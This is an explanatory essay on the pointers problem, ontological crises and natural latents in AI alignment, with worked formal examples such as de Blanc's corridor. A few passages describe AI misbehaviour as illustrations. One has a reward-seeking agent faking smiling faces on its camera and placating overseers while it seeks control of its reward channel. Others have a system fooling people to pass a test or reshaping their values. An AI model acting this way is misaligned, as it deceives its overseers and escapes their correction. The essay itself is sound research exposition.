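# The pointers problem and ontological crises in learned AI systems

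## What are the pointers problem and an ontological crisis?

The pointers problem and the ontological crisis are problems in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Both arise because an agent's goals refer to things in its picture of the world, which can differ from the world itself, from another agent's picture, and from the agent's own later picture. Wentworth (2020) gave the pointers problem its best-known form in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay about what in the world, if anything, a person's values refer to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described ontological crises, which occur when an agent replaces its picture of the world and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one.

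Ana's father lives alone in another town, and she phones him on Sundays. She uses his voice and how long he stays on the line to infer whether he is lonely, and she expects that a visit would cheer him up more than a parcel would. Her world model is whatever she uses to predict how her surroundings will behave and how they will respond to her actions. Her father's loneliness is a latent variable in that model, meaning a quantity she infers from observations but never observes directly. Her ontology is the set of things and variables that make up the model, which here are people, moods, towns and phone calls.

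Suppose Ana also had a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers when her father is less lonely. She would act to make the expected number as high as possible, meaning the average over the outcomes she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. The function's input is his loneliness, not the tone of his voice. If he learned to sound cheerful on Sundays but was just as lonely, Ana would feel better even though nothing she cares about had improved.

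### Values over things nobody observes

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, models a person as an ideal reasoner of the textbook kind. The reasoner's world model is a causal graph: a network of variables X, with arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and with probabilities for each variable given its causes. The reasoner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action A that maximises

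E[u(X) | do(A)]

which is the expected value of the utility function u, supposing that the reasoner steps in and does A. Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between the reasoner and its environment. Real people are nothing like this, but the simplification helps his case, because the trouble turns up even without human irrationality.

The key assumption is that most of the variables in X are latent. People's raw data are photon counts in the eye and vibrations in the ear, and they infer the existence of trees, cars, other people and atoms from those data. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner couldn't deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, however sharp. Yet people's values are about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about photon counts, so u is mostly a function of latent variables.

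The reasoner may therefore never find out how well things went. In a later review of his own essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician removed the plaque at the last minute, Wentworth would lose something he cared about and never know. This is consistent with expected utility theory, which requires an expectation of the value but doesn't require the reasoner to ever learn the true value.

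The model also has to cover a world much larger than the head that holds it. Wentworth's solution comes from lazy evaluation, a programming technique that can represent an infinite list in finite memory by storing a rule for generating the entries and computing only the ones the program needs. A world model can work the same way, and so can a utility function. If u is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the reasoner can compare its options by computing f(X₃) for each and ignoring the rest of the sum. This lets someone value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about the stranger, since nothing they do affects that person in a way they could predict.

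### The tension

The inputs to a person's values seem to be the actual states of variables in that person's model of the world. Complete physical states of the world seem to be the wrong inputs, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The person's own estimates seem wrong too. Ana wants her father to be well, and a pill that made her believe he was well would not give her what she wants. But her father's health, as she thinks of it, is a variable in her model, and nothing guarantees that the world contains anything to match it.

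Wentworth gives the difficult example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. What should a helpful AI do if there are no ghosts? Wentworth calls it a "type error" to talk about values "actually being satisfied" outside the person's model of the world. Programmers use this term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

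The pointers problem is the problem of saying what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables that someone's values are about. As Wentworth states it, the problem also includes defining "corresponds" precisely enough that an AI could use it as an objective. The name reflects how people experience their own concepts. A tree feels like a thing in the world rather than a variable in a model, and the mental item feels like a pointer to it.

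Some variables in a person's world model correspond to nothing in the world, as with ghosts and probably perpetual motion machines. The variable for trees is more likely to correspond to something, because the pattern occurs in many places on Earth, and an alien with a radically different world model could still notice that examining one tree yields information about others. A solution to the pointers problem would have to determine whether a given variable corresponds to anything, and if so, to what.

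Without one, an AI built to help Ana must either plan with her world model, which means inheriting her mistakes and predicting badly, or plan with its own better model, where the inputs to her utility function may not exist. Engineering the AI's model better does not help, because the designers cannot choose the human's model.

Wentworth traces several familiar failures to this. In one, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. When pictures do show mass graves, mostly in shots of news broadcasts, the person ranks the world low. The AI concludes that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. It has optimised the person's estimate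 of utility instead of the utility itself. Wentworth adds that even this diagnosis assumes the pointers problem is solved, since an estimate can be wrong only if there is a real value to compare it with.

Instead of using pictures, the AI could describe the actions it could take and let the person rank those. That might work for a reasoner with unlimited computing power and an accurate model of the world. But real people cannot trace all the consequences of an action, and their models may be too poor to predict them correctly. Some actions may not fit into a person's model at all. A premodern thinker's model, for example, could not have represented genetic engineering.

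The AI also cannot learn what people value just by watching what they do. A person's choices depend only on their estimates of the variables those choices influence. If Ana will never affect someone's happiness, her behaviour does not reveal whether she cares about that person, even if she cares a great deal. So many very different utility functions would fit a person's behaviour even if that person reasoned perfectly and had no bias or weakness of will.

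In 2020, Wentworth considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates humans. He thought the difficulty lay in the pointers rather than the values.

### Depression, ghosts and Demski's variations

Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, replied by pulling apart several problems that readers had run together. Behind all of them stands Goodhart's law, here the claim that an approximation of what people value is almost never good enough once something optimises hard for it. Demski then distinguishes five difficulties:

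- People lack the processing power to evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what it would mean for them to evaluate better than they can ("amplified values").
- Nobody can write human values out in full, so a small amount of information has to direct a system towards learning them (the "compressed pointer").
- Behaviour does not identify values. Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations does not cure this, and that a learner can easily arrive at a utility function with its sign reversed.
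- Even a perfectly extracted utility function uses the person's ontology, and the AI may use another ("ontology mismatch").
- A system that must satisfy human values while still unsure of them has an incentive to change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Demski reads Wentworth's essay as mainly about ontology mismatch, with some of the amplification problem mixed in. The definition above also describes ontology mismatch.

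His own example is depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition behind many symptoms, though many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. In the example, humans cannot hold this more detailed view in their heads, while an AI holds it and has no variable for depression. The humans want depression gone. The AI should not try to convince them that it is gone, and it would waste what it knows if it fell back on their cruder model.

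According to Demski, latent variables start out as conveniences that fit the data, shorten the description and make the model faster to run. People get into this position when they come to value these variables as though they were additional facts about the world.

Wentworth suggested treating the two ontologies as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski doubts that a good translation will always exist, and would rather have the system fail gracefully than act on the least bad one. He starts instead from the perspective of the person being helped. You might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is over your own, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. Likewise, an AI tracks a variable you care about if, according to your model, its estimates correlate with the truth. If the test were correlation with your own estimates, the AI could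 pass it by fooling you. The proposal doesn't require a translation between ontologies, but it relies on people's ability to tell who tracks the truth, which is much easier with a psychiatrist than with a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

Demski also revises the ghost example, which had confused readers because it was unclear why people shouldn't just forget about ghosts that don't exist. In the new version, a community explains honesty, diligence and not murdering one's relatives as ways of keeping the ancestors' ghosts happy, then learns that ghosts do not exist. Its members could keep these values without the explanation, drop everything they had justified by ghosts and value only physical pleasure, beauty and some dancing, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. There would be no problem if the AI knew how they would react and they trusted that reaction.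 Demski considers the case hard when they do not trust it and need philosophical help to work out what to care about now.

The pointers problem looks a lot like an ontological crisis. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay restates the problem as one in which a user maximises the expectation of a utility function over latent variables, the AI has a different and better model, and the function must be translated from the user's model to the AI's. The reviewer considers this important but not especially novel, and very similar to de Blanc's problem. The reviewer also says that Wentworth leaves out the user's learning.

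The reviewer would therefore give the user a loosely specified core ontology and require every detailed hypothesis about the world to include a map back to that core, so that the utility function has an input whichever hypothesis the agent adopts. The drawback is that the core can never change, so the agent has to fit whatever it discovers into it.

### One mind over time

de Blanc starts from the remark that an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent. His agent begins with an ontology that its programmers understand, and they specify a utility function over the states of that ontology. Later the agent upgrades.

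An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new world model in which its utility function is undefined or ambiguous. For example, suppose an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the programmers can state the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics. Its utility still depends on temperature, and temperature on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in the quantum model, which may not refer to them. The agent now predicts its environment better but cannot tell which of two futures it prefers. It cannot plan towards its goal until it resolves the crisis.

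One could sidestep all this by defining utility over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, does so: it maximises the values that arrive through a reward channel. de Blanc is dissatisfied with this approach because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may seek to manipulate. (His own proposal is to map the states of the new model onto those of the old one, by a method he describes as ad hoc.)

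Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes the same point with an agent that earns reward when smiling human faces appear in its video feed. A capable enough agent will put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Human overseers could penalise such tricks, but then the agent would have reason to placate them while it looked for a way to take permanent control of the reward channel.

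### The diamond maximiser

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, listed a version of this difficulty among the open technical problems in its research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it ontology identification. The problem is how to find the ontology of given goals inside a given world model, and which types of world model allow this.

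To avoid arguments about human flourishing, the MIRI researchers chose a goal with a precise definition. The agent's score is the amount of diamond, meaning the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. In the formal theory, however, a world model is a Turing machine (an idealised computer program) together with a record of observations and actions. Computing the score therefore requires identifying which parts of the program, if any, represent the atoms.

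Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website that explained alignment topics, considers how to design a diamond maximiser, assuming unlimited computing power. The entry separates two obstacles. The first is an unknown substrate, where the programmers do not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define carbon by its six protons, and protons by quarks, but there may be something under the quarks. The second is an unknown representation, where the programmers know what a diamond is but not how the agent's model represents one. If the agent's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict a webcam's output, people can interpret only the predictions. The program the agent settles on could contain a complete atomic simulation in a format that nobody can decode. Defining the goal in terms of the webcam's output would not solve this, because the agent would then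 produce pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds.

Suppose the programmers restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900, so that they can read its model and count the carbon with a few lines of code. Then they run it in the real universe, where experiments give quantum results. The agent cannot consider the possibility that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation still open to it is that it lives in a classical universe containing an enormous computer made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. So it tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation, with unpredictable effects on ours. The fixed ontology prevents an ontological crisis but leaves the agent with false beliefs about the universe it is in. Arbital's entry points out that giving zero probability to every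 universe made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as giving all of them the same utility, so in effect the agent cares only about carbon that has no parts.

Common sense suggests that an agent that learns about nuclei should instead decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital's entry calls this utility rebinding but offers no formula for it, partly because rebinding can require a new value judgement. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, which raises the question of whether it should count. The entry compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Once "person" is broken down into brain regions and cognitive abilities, some creatures turn out to have only some of them, and people never had to decide such cases when they used the old category.

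These problems can arise before an agent discovers any new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised the laws of nature. Asking the programmers what to do may not help, because the agent first has to identify "the programmers" in its new ontology.

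A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that the difficulty is an artefact of the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into a model, which the commenter says everyone agrees is a dead end for real goals. The commenter argues that whatever process taught the system what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics, or the old concept would adjust along with the system's other beliefs. The commenter does grant that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a real problem. The objection seems right about hand-written goals, but for learned goals it assumes that the concept and the system's motivation survive the change together, which is an empirical question.

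### Two problems with the same assumptions

The pointers problem concerns reference, either between a mind and the world or between two minds, and can arise at a single moment, whereas an ontological crisis happens to one mind over time. Either problem can occur without the other. Someone who believes in ghosts and never revises a belief will never have an ontological crisis, but an AI that serves this person faces the pointers problem from the start. Conversely, de Blanc's programmers wrote their agent's first ontology themselves and know what each variable in it stands for, but the agent still has an ontological crisis when it adopts quantum physics.

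The diamond maximiser can run into both problems. Finding the programmers' concept of diamond in a model that the agent has built is a pointers problem, and discovering that carbon has parts causes an ontological crisis. The mathematics overlaps because each problem requires a map between the variables of two models. But an agent in an ontological crisis can in principle inspect both its old model and its new one, whereas nobody can inspect a person's world model directly. Wentworth assumes that the AI observes only the person's behaviour and perhaps the physical system that produces it.

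Both problems presuppose an explicit agent, meaning one with a world model whose variables can be identified and a separate utility function that takes those variables as inputs. The pointers problem also presupposes that the human has this structure. One commenter on Demski's post rejects that assumption, arguing that people do not have utility functions.

Engineers who train a neural network write neither a world model nor a utility function. They adjust the network's weights until its outputs score well, which produces a policy, a mapping from what the system has observed to what it does. A world model, or something that works like a utility function, may or may not have formed in the weights. If there is no separate utility function, there is none to lose its inputs when the network's concepts change. The network will still act after the change, though, and it is not obvious what would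 keep its actions tied to the things people wanted it to care about.

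## Can a utility function be translated into a new world model?

An agent with an explicit utility function that replaces its world model could look for a rule that turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one, and then apply the old utility function to the result. De Blanc built such a rule for a small class of models and tried it on a toy example. In that example the rule works well for one goal, but other goals need information that neither model contains.

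### A map from new states to old ones

The rule applies to finite state models. Such a model has a fixed list of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, which gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. The new state then produces a sensor reading, and a single sensor matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state.

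Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U gives a number to each state of O₀, so the useful direction for a map is backwards, from O₁ to O₀. With such a map φ, the composed function U∘φ (apply φ, then U) gives a number to each state of O₁. de Blanc lets φ be stochastic, which means that it can spread a new state over several old ones, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states r:

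(U∘φ)(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U(r)

Any φ would give the agent a complete utility function, but most of these functions would be absurd. de Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have identical structures, φ should pair up the corresponding states, and if the structures are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He expects the models to have some resemblance because both describe the same reality.

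To find a φ like this, he fits it together with a second map that runs from old states to new ones. He writes the second map as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. The pair is good if each model can simulate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, you could translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction:

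φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

Sensor readings need no translation back, since both models use the same set of readings. The conditions on them are simpler:

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

de Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He adds the mismatches up and searches for the two maps that make the total as small as possible. (His printed formula for the total contains an extra map in the sensor terms, so the matrices there have incompatible sizes. The conditions above follow his description in words.)

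The search does not use the utility function. Programmers could therefore write the function once, for a model they understand, and have software translate it to a family of other models before they switch the agent on. The agent would then always have a utility function, as long as its new model belonged to that family.

### The corridor with a fifth square

The toy agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two middle squares look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the squares, from left to right, are 0, 0, 0, 1. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

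de Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still go to the right end. At a stretch, it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought. He ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random numbers and keeps any small change that improves the fit. The search settled on several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
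|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end squares correspond to the old end squares, and the new middle square is split about evenly between the two old middle squares. Multiplying the old utilities by this matrix gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the agent correctly goes to the right-hand end.

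That goal is easy to translate because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. Suppose instead that the goal were to stand on the second square from the left, with utilities 0, 1, 0, 0. The multiplication then selects the second row of the matrix, so the new utilities are 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The agent still values the second square most, but it now values the middle square about half as much.

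It is hard to say whether this is right. In the old corridor, the second square from the left was also two steps from the right end, but in the new corridor those are different squares. If the programmers wanted the agent next to the left-hand square, the middle square should have utility 0. If they wanted it two steps from the right end, the middle square should have utility 1 and the second square 0. The computed utilities match neither goal. They also affect behaviour once moving reduces utility. For example, if each step subtracts 0.5, an agent on the middle square would stay there.

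There is no hidden fact about which old square the middle one really is, so the figure 0.503 is not a probability, even though it looks like one. The programmers never had to choose between the two descriptions, so their utility function does not specify which to use. The diamond maximiser had the same problem with carbon-14.

de Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but generous for the new middle square, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and lands on each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36.

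The method also preserves only what makes a difference to predictions. In Wentworth's example, a technician might remove a plaque from a spacecraft without Wentworth ever knowing. If Wentworth thought removal was as likely as not, and nothing he could later see or do depended on it, the states of his model with and without the plaque would play the same role in every prediction. A search for φ could find the matching pair of states in a new model but could not determine which state corresponded to which. Both ways of matching them would fit equally well, and one would reverse his preference.

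de Blanc presents the method as a way to open the subject rather than close it. It covers one class of models, and the computation becomes impractical when they are large. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous. He also wonders whether the agent should have two models at all. It could have a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and generalise from those to the rest. And since people go through ontological crises too, he suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values.

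### Latent variables that carry over

One can also ask which variables in one model are sure to have a counterpart in the other, whatever the other looks like, rather than looking for the best map between two given models. This question is motivated by the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth describes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* as the claim that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that many different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts. If so, the things people care about would tend to have counterparts in an AI's world model and in whatever model the AI adopts next. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a 2024 post, adds that an AI pursuing human values would have to attach its own goals to those counterparts, not just keep track of what humans mean by their concepts.

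*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when a counterpart must exist. Two ideal Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there. Each explains the observations with their own latent variable. These latent variables need not match because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two theories can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal workings.

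The theorem relies on two properties. A latent variable Λ has the mediation property if X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once you know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because earlier rolls help you guess later ones only by revealing the bias. Once you know the bias, the earlier rolls don't help. A latent variable has the redundancy property if you can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. For example, you can tell the colour of a bicycle in a photograph from any small patch of its frame. A natural latent has both the mediation and redundancy properties.

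Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed box. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart and each contains a great many molecules, either one gives you a very precise estimate of the temperature. Once you know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no further information about those in the other. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly report on his research, explains that each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving. After a short time, only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, are useful for prediction, whether the observer is a person or a superintelligence.

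The central result is that any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every variable that is redundant across them. Suppose that Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant, and that Alice's could still be either a or b once you know the value of Bob's. Alice's value can be determined from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's value, so X₁ would sometimes indicate a while X₂ indicated b. This contradicts redundancy, which requires both to give the same value, so Bob's value must determine Alice's.

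Now let Alice be the agent before it changes its model and Bob the same agent afterwards. If Alice's utility function takes a natural latent as its input, there is a function from Bob's latent variable to Alice's. That function serves as φ for this variable, without splitting anything in half. If Bob's variable is also natural, each variable determines the other, so they differ only in how their values are labelled.

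Natural latents are also the only latent variables with this guarantee. Bob may use any variable that mediates, including X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. The same is true of X₂. If Alice wants a translation from every variable Bob might use, she must therefore be able to determine hers from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. This argument assumes that her variable mediates, because otherwise a constant, which can be determined from anything, would also qualify. A variable that is not natural may still have a counterpart in a particular new model, but this is not guaranteed.

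The theorem still applies when both properties hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, so knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

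The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and an agent with a new world model would likewise have to find the right variable in it.

### When the new model predicts better

The most troublesome assumption is that both agents make the same predictions. An agent usually changes its world model because the new one predicts better, which means that the two models' predictions differ. In the corridor, the old model predicts that getting from the left end to the right end takes three steps, and the new model predicts that it takes four.

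The damage is limited because the agents have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is how old scientific concepts survive. General relativity has to reproduce Newton's predictions where Newton was right, so natural latents in that domain should carry over. The same might be true for the temperature-keeping agent. Its old and new physics describe the molecules differently, so the molecules cannot serve as the shared observations, but both would predict much the same readings from thermometers in two corners of the room. A goal stated in terms of temperature could then survive the change in physics even though the definition in terms of atoms did not.

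The theorem can fail when two agents' distributions are only approximately the same, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a communication channel carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the channel works, so that the output equals the input, and gives a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰ to its being broken, with an output unrelated to the input. The other agent reverses these probabilities. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's beliefs into the other's, so the two distributions are close in KL divergence compared with the million bits in the message. Yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. The first agent's latent is the whole message, while the second's is empty because there is no connection between input and output to explain.

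One commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* asks whether this is a fault. Suppose a short paper reports an experiment that decides between two competing theories of brain activity. Researchers who read it may rightly reorganise all their concepts, although the paper contains very little information compared with a brain. This is a fair defence of natural latents as an account of good reasoning, but it does not help anyone carry a utility function through the change. If an agent valued the content of the message, its utility function would lose its input after 50 bits of evidence, however reasonable the agent's new beliefs were. Another reply in the discussion suggests, more encouragingly, that a realistic agent might keep separate concepts for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against each other, instead of blending the concepts into one set.

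Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair for the channel example by constructing the two latents differently. The latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the observations. Wentworth and Lorell later extended this to other cases, with an error bound that grows with the number of variables and that they call mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* offers another partial repair, for agents that mix several probability distributions. It proves that if a latent stays natural however the weights of the mixture change, it is natural for each distribution separately. An agent undecided between two theories of physics holds such a mixture, so it could look for latents of this kind and attach its goals to them before settling on a theory, though the theorem does not guarantee that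 it will find any.

In the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the authors confirm that the main theorem can fail when predictions agree only approximately. They add that a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis, does not have this weakness. A good approximate result for realistic agents would be valuable because, as one commenter works out, it would mean that wherever a superintelligence predicted only slightly better than people, its concepts would have to map approximately onto human concepts.

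### Noise, loneliness and monogamy

The redundancy condition is hard to meet even when predictions agree. Another commenter on *Natural Latents* observes that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data does not settle. For example, neither a Sunday phone call nor a neighbour's report settles whether Ana's father is lonely. The latent variables that gave rise to the pointers problem often fail the redundancy test.

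More data can help. A single roll reveals little about a loaded die's bias, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that the first 500 rolls and the second 500 give nearly the same estimate of it. Phone calls from one year might likewise lead to the same conclusion as calls from another about whether Ana's father is a lonely man. They would not lead to the same conclusion about whether he was lonely on one particular afternoon, which may be what Ana cares about.

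*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows that a small amount of noise can remove an exact natural latent. In its example, two people each receive a copy of the same coin flip, except that one person's copy is replaced with a fresh flip 1% of the time. The copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but the only thing that both people can compute with certainty from their own copy is a constant.

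A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, derives a rule that links the remaining errors. Let r₁ be what X₁ adds to your knowledge of Λ when you already have X₂, let r₂ be the reverse, and let I stand for shared information. For any latent variable,

r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The last term is the failure of mediation. If two observers have noisy, normally distributed data with correlation ρ, and Λ explains all of the connection between them, at least one observer is missing ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more of information about Λ. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the observers' data become more alike, and drops to zero only when the data are identical. Likewise, however many rolls of the loaded die Alice has seen, an equal number from Bob would give her roughly half a bit more information about the bias.

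Half a bit is a small loss for a rich concept, and leaving a little of the connection unexplained reduces it further. In one case, leaving 7% unexplained cuts the loss by 40%. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*, which summarises the series, predicts that as two observers' views drift apart, their shared concepts will lose components one at a time instead of gradually blurring. A utility function that depended on one of the lost components would lose that input entirely.

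These figures apply to stochastic latent variables, which can contain some randomness, whereas the translation theorem needs a deterministic one, which the observations determine. In 2025 it was unknown whether the existence of a good stochastic latent always implies the existence of a good deterministic one. *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) proves that it does, though readers are still hoping for a tighter error bound.

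The kind of concept involved seems to be a bigger obstacle than noise. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 essay, criticizes work on the theory for repeatedly using examples such as gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, and hardly ever dealing with friendship, loyalty or goodness. Dogs are meant to work roughly as the die does. According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, the general properties of dogs are what different dogs have in common. *A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes a graded list of test cases that starts with balls, oranges and a box of gas, moves to dogs in general and one dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

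The follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, explains the statistical framework and acknowledges that natural latents are hard to find because the conditions are so strict. It also stresses that latents belong to an environment, so aliens might lack our concepts until they had observed Earth. Neither essay constructs a natural latent for monogamy or consciousness, so the approach is still a plan.

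Readers of the list have raised harder cases. One doubts that chairs form a natural category, since what a stool and an aeroplane seat have in common is that a person can sit on them. Another asks about honesty. People who put out poisoned ant bait deceive the ants, but few would call them dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. A superintelligence might regard people the same way. A commenter on *The Plan* objects more generally that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work. These concepts could then be natural for people but not for an AI, even if the theory works well for gases.

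That objection is strongest where the AI has no reason to model people closely. An AI that predicts human behaviour has to track whatever explains it, and love explains a good deal of it. But a variable can predict what people do for love without matching the judgments they would reach about new cases on reflection, and the theorem covers only the variable's role in explaining the observations.

### One name for several problems

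One method may not suit concepts as different as temperature and loneliness. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems that vary widely in difficulty, and that researchers should start with the easy ones.

Some of them concern granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes things. In the simplest cases, a bridge law connects a category in one theory to a category in another, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. This is close to the main example of a natural latent, so the translation theorem has worked best in the cases where Pärnpuu expects the least trouble.

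Multiple realisability is harder. People and chimpanzees can both be in pain although their brains differ, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. An agent that moves to the more detailed model has to recognise that these different arrangements fall under the same concept, and no single bridge law covers them all. The hardest cases are incommensurable theories, a notion Pärnpuu takes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the motion of the planets well, but "mass" has a different meaning in each. The agent would need to understand both theories to connect the two concepts, because collecting more data would not connect them.

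In other cases, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that drives people to work because this helps the economy. After learning astronomy, the agent may stop driving them because each trip achieves practically nothing on the scale of the universe. It ought to ignore this wider context. But a language program that has judged texts only by their letters ought to take punctuation into account once it discovers it.

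Pärnpuu also reworks de Blanc's corridor as a grid of four rows, in which the agent can move only along its own row. If another row turns out to have a fifth square, the agent cannot reach the rightmost square in the world. It then has to decide whether its goal was about that square or only about the end of its own row.

Social concepts change when people use them differently. The word "person" once excluded slaves in many societies. A medical agent that defines humans in purely biological terms could harm patients who have artificial organs or computer chips in their brains. An agent can learn about social concepts from how people talk and behave, which would not help it with undiscovered physics. But people's behaviour is not always a good guide to what their concepts should mean, as their treatment of civilians in wartime shows.

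Pärnpuu treats goals that rest on a mistake as a special case. Someone in the Middle Ages who believed that witches cause disease might have built a machine to reduce disease by killing witches. The machine would eventually detect that the killings had no effect on disease, but no bridge law maps witches onto bacteria. The machine's builder, like the community that was good for the sake of its ancestors' ghosts, would have to work out what the goal had been for.

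Pärnpuu accepts that the categories overlap, and a unified solution may still turn up. For changes of context, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its goal under both the old and new models and keep the model with the better success rate. This seems risky, because the agent could keep a model in which the goal merely looked easier to achieve. Pärnpuu's more basic test is whether a reinterpretation preserves the intent behind the goal. This test gives sensible answers about the driver and the punctuation, and it would settle which square the corridor agent should stand on. But the intent is in the programmers' heads, not in either of the agent's models, so an agent that applies this test has to solve the pointers problem to get through its ontological crisis.

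## Does a utility function have to be defined over a world model?

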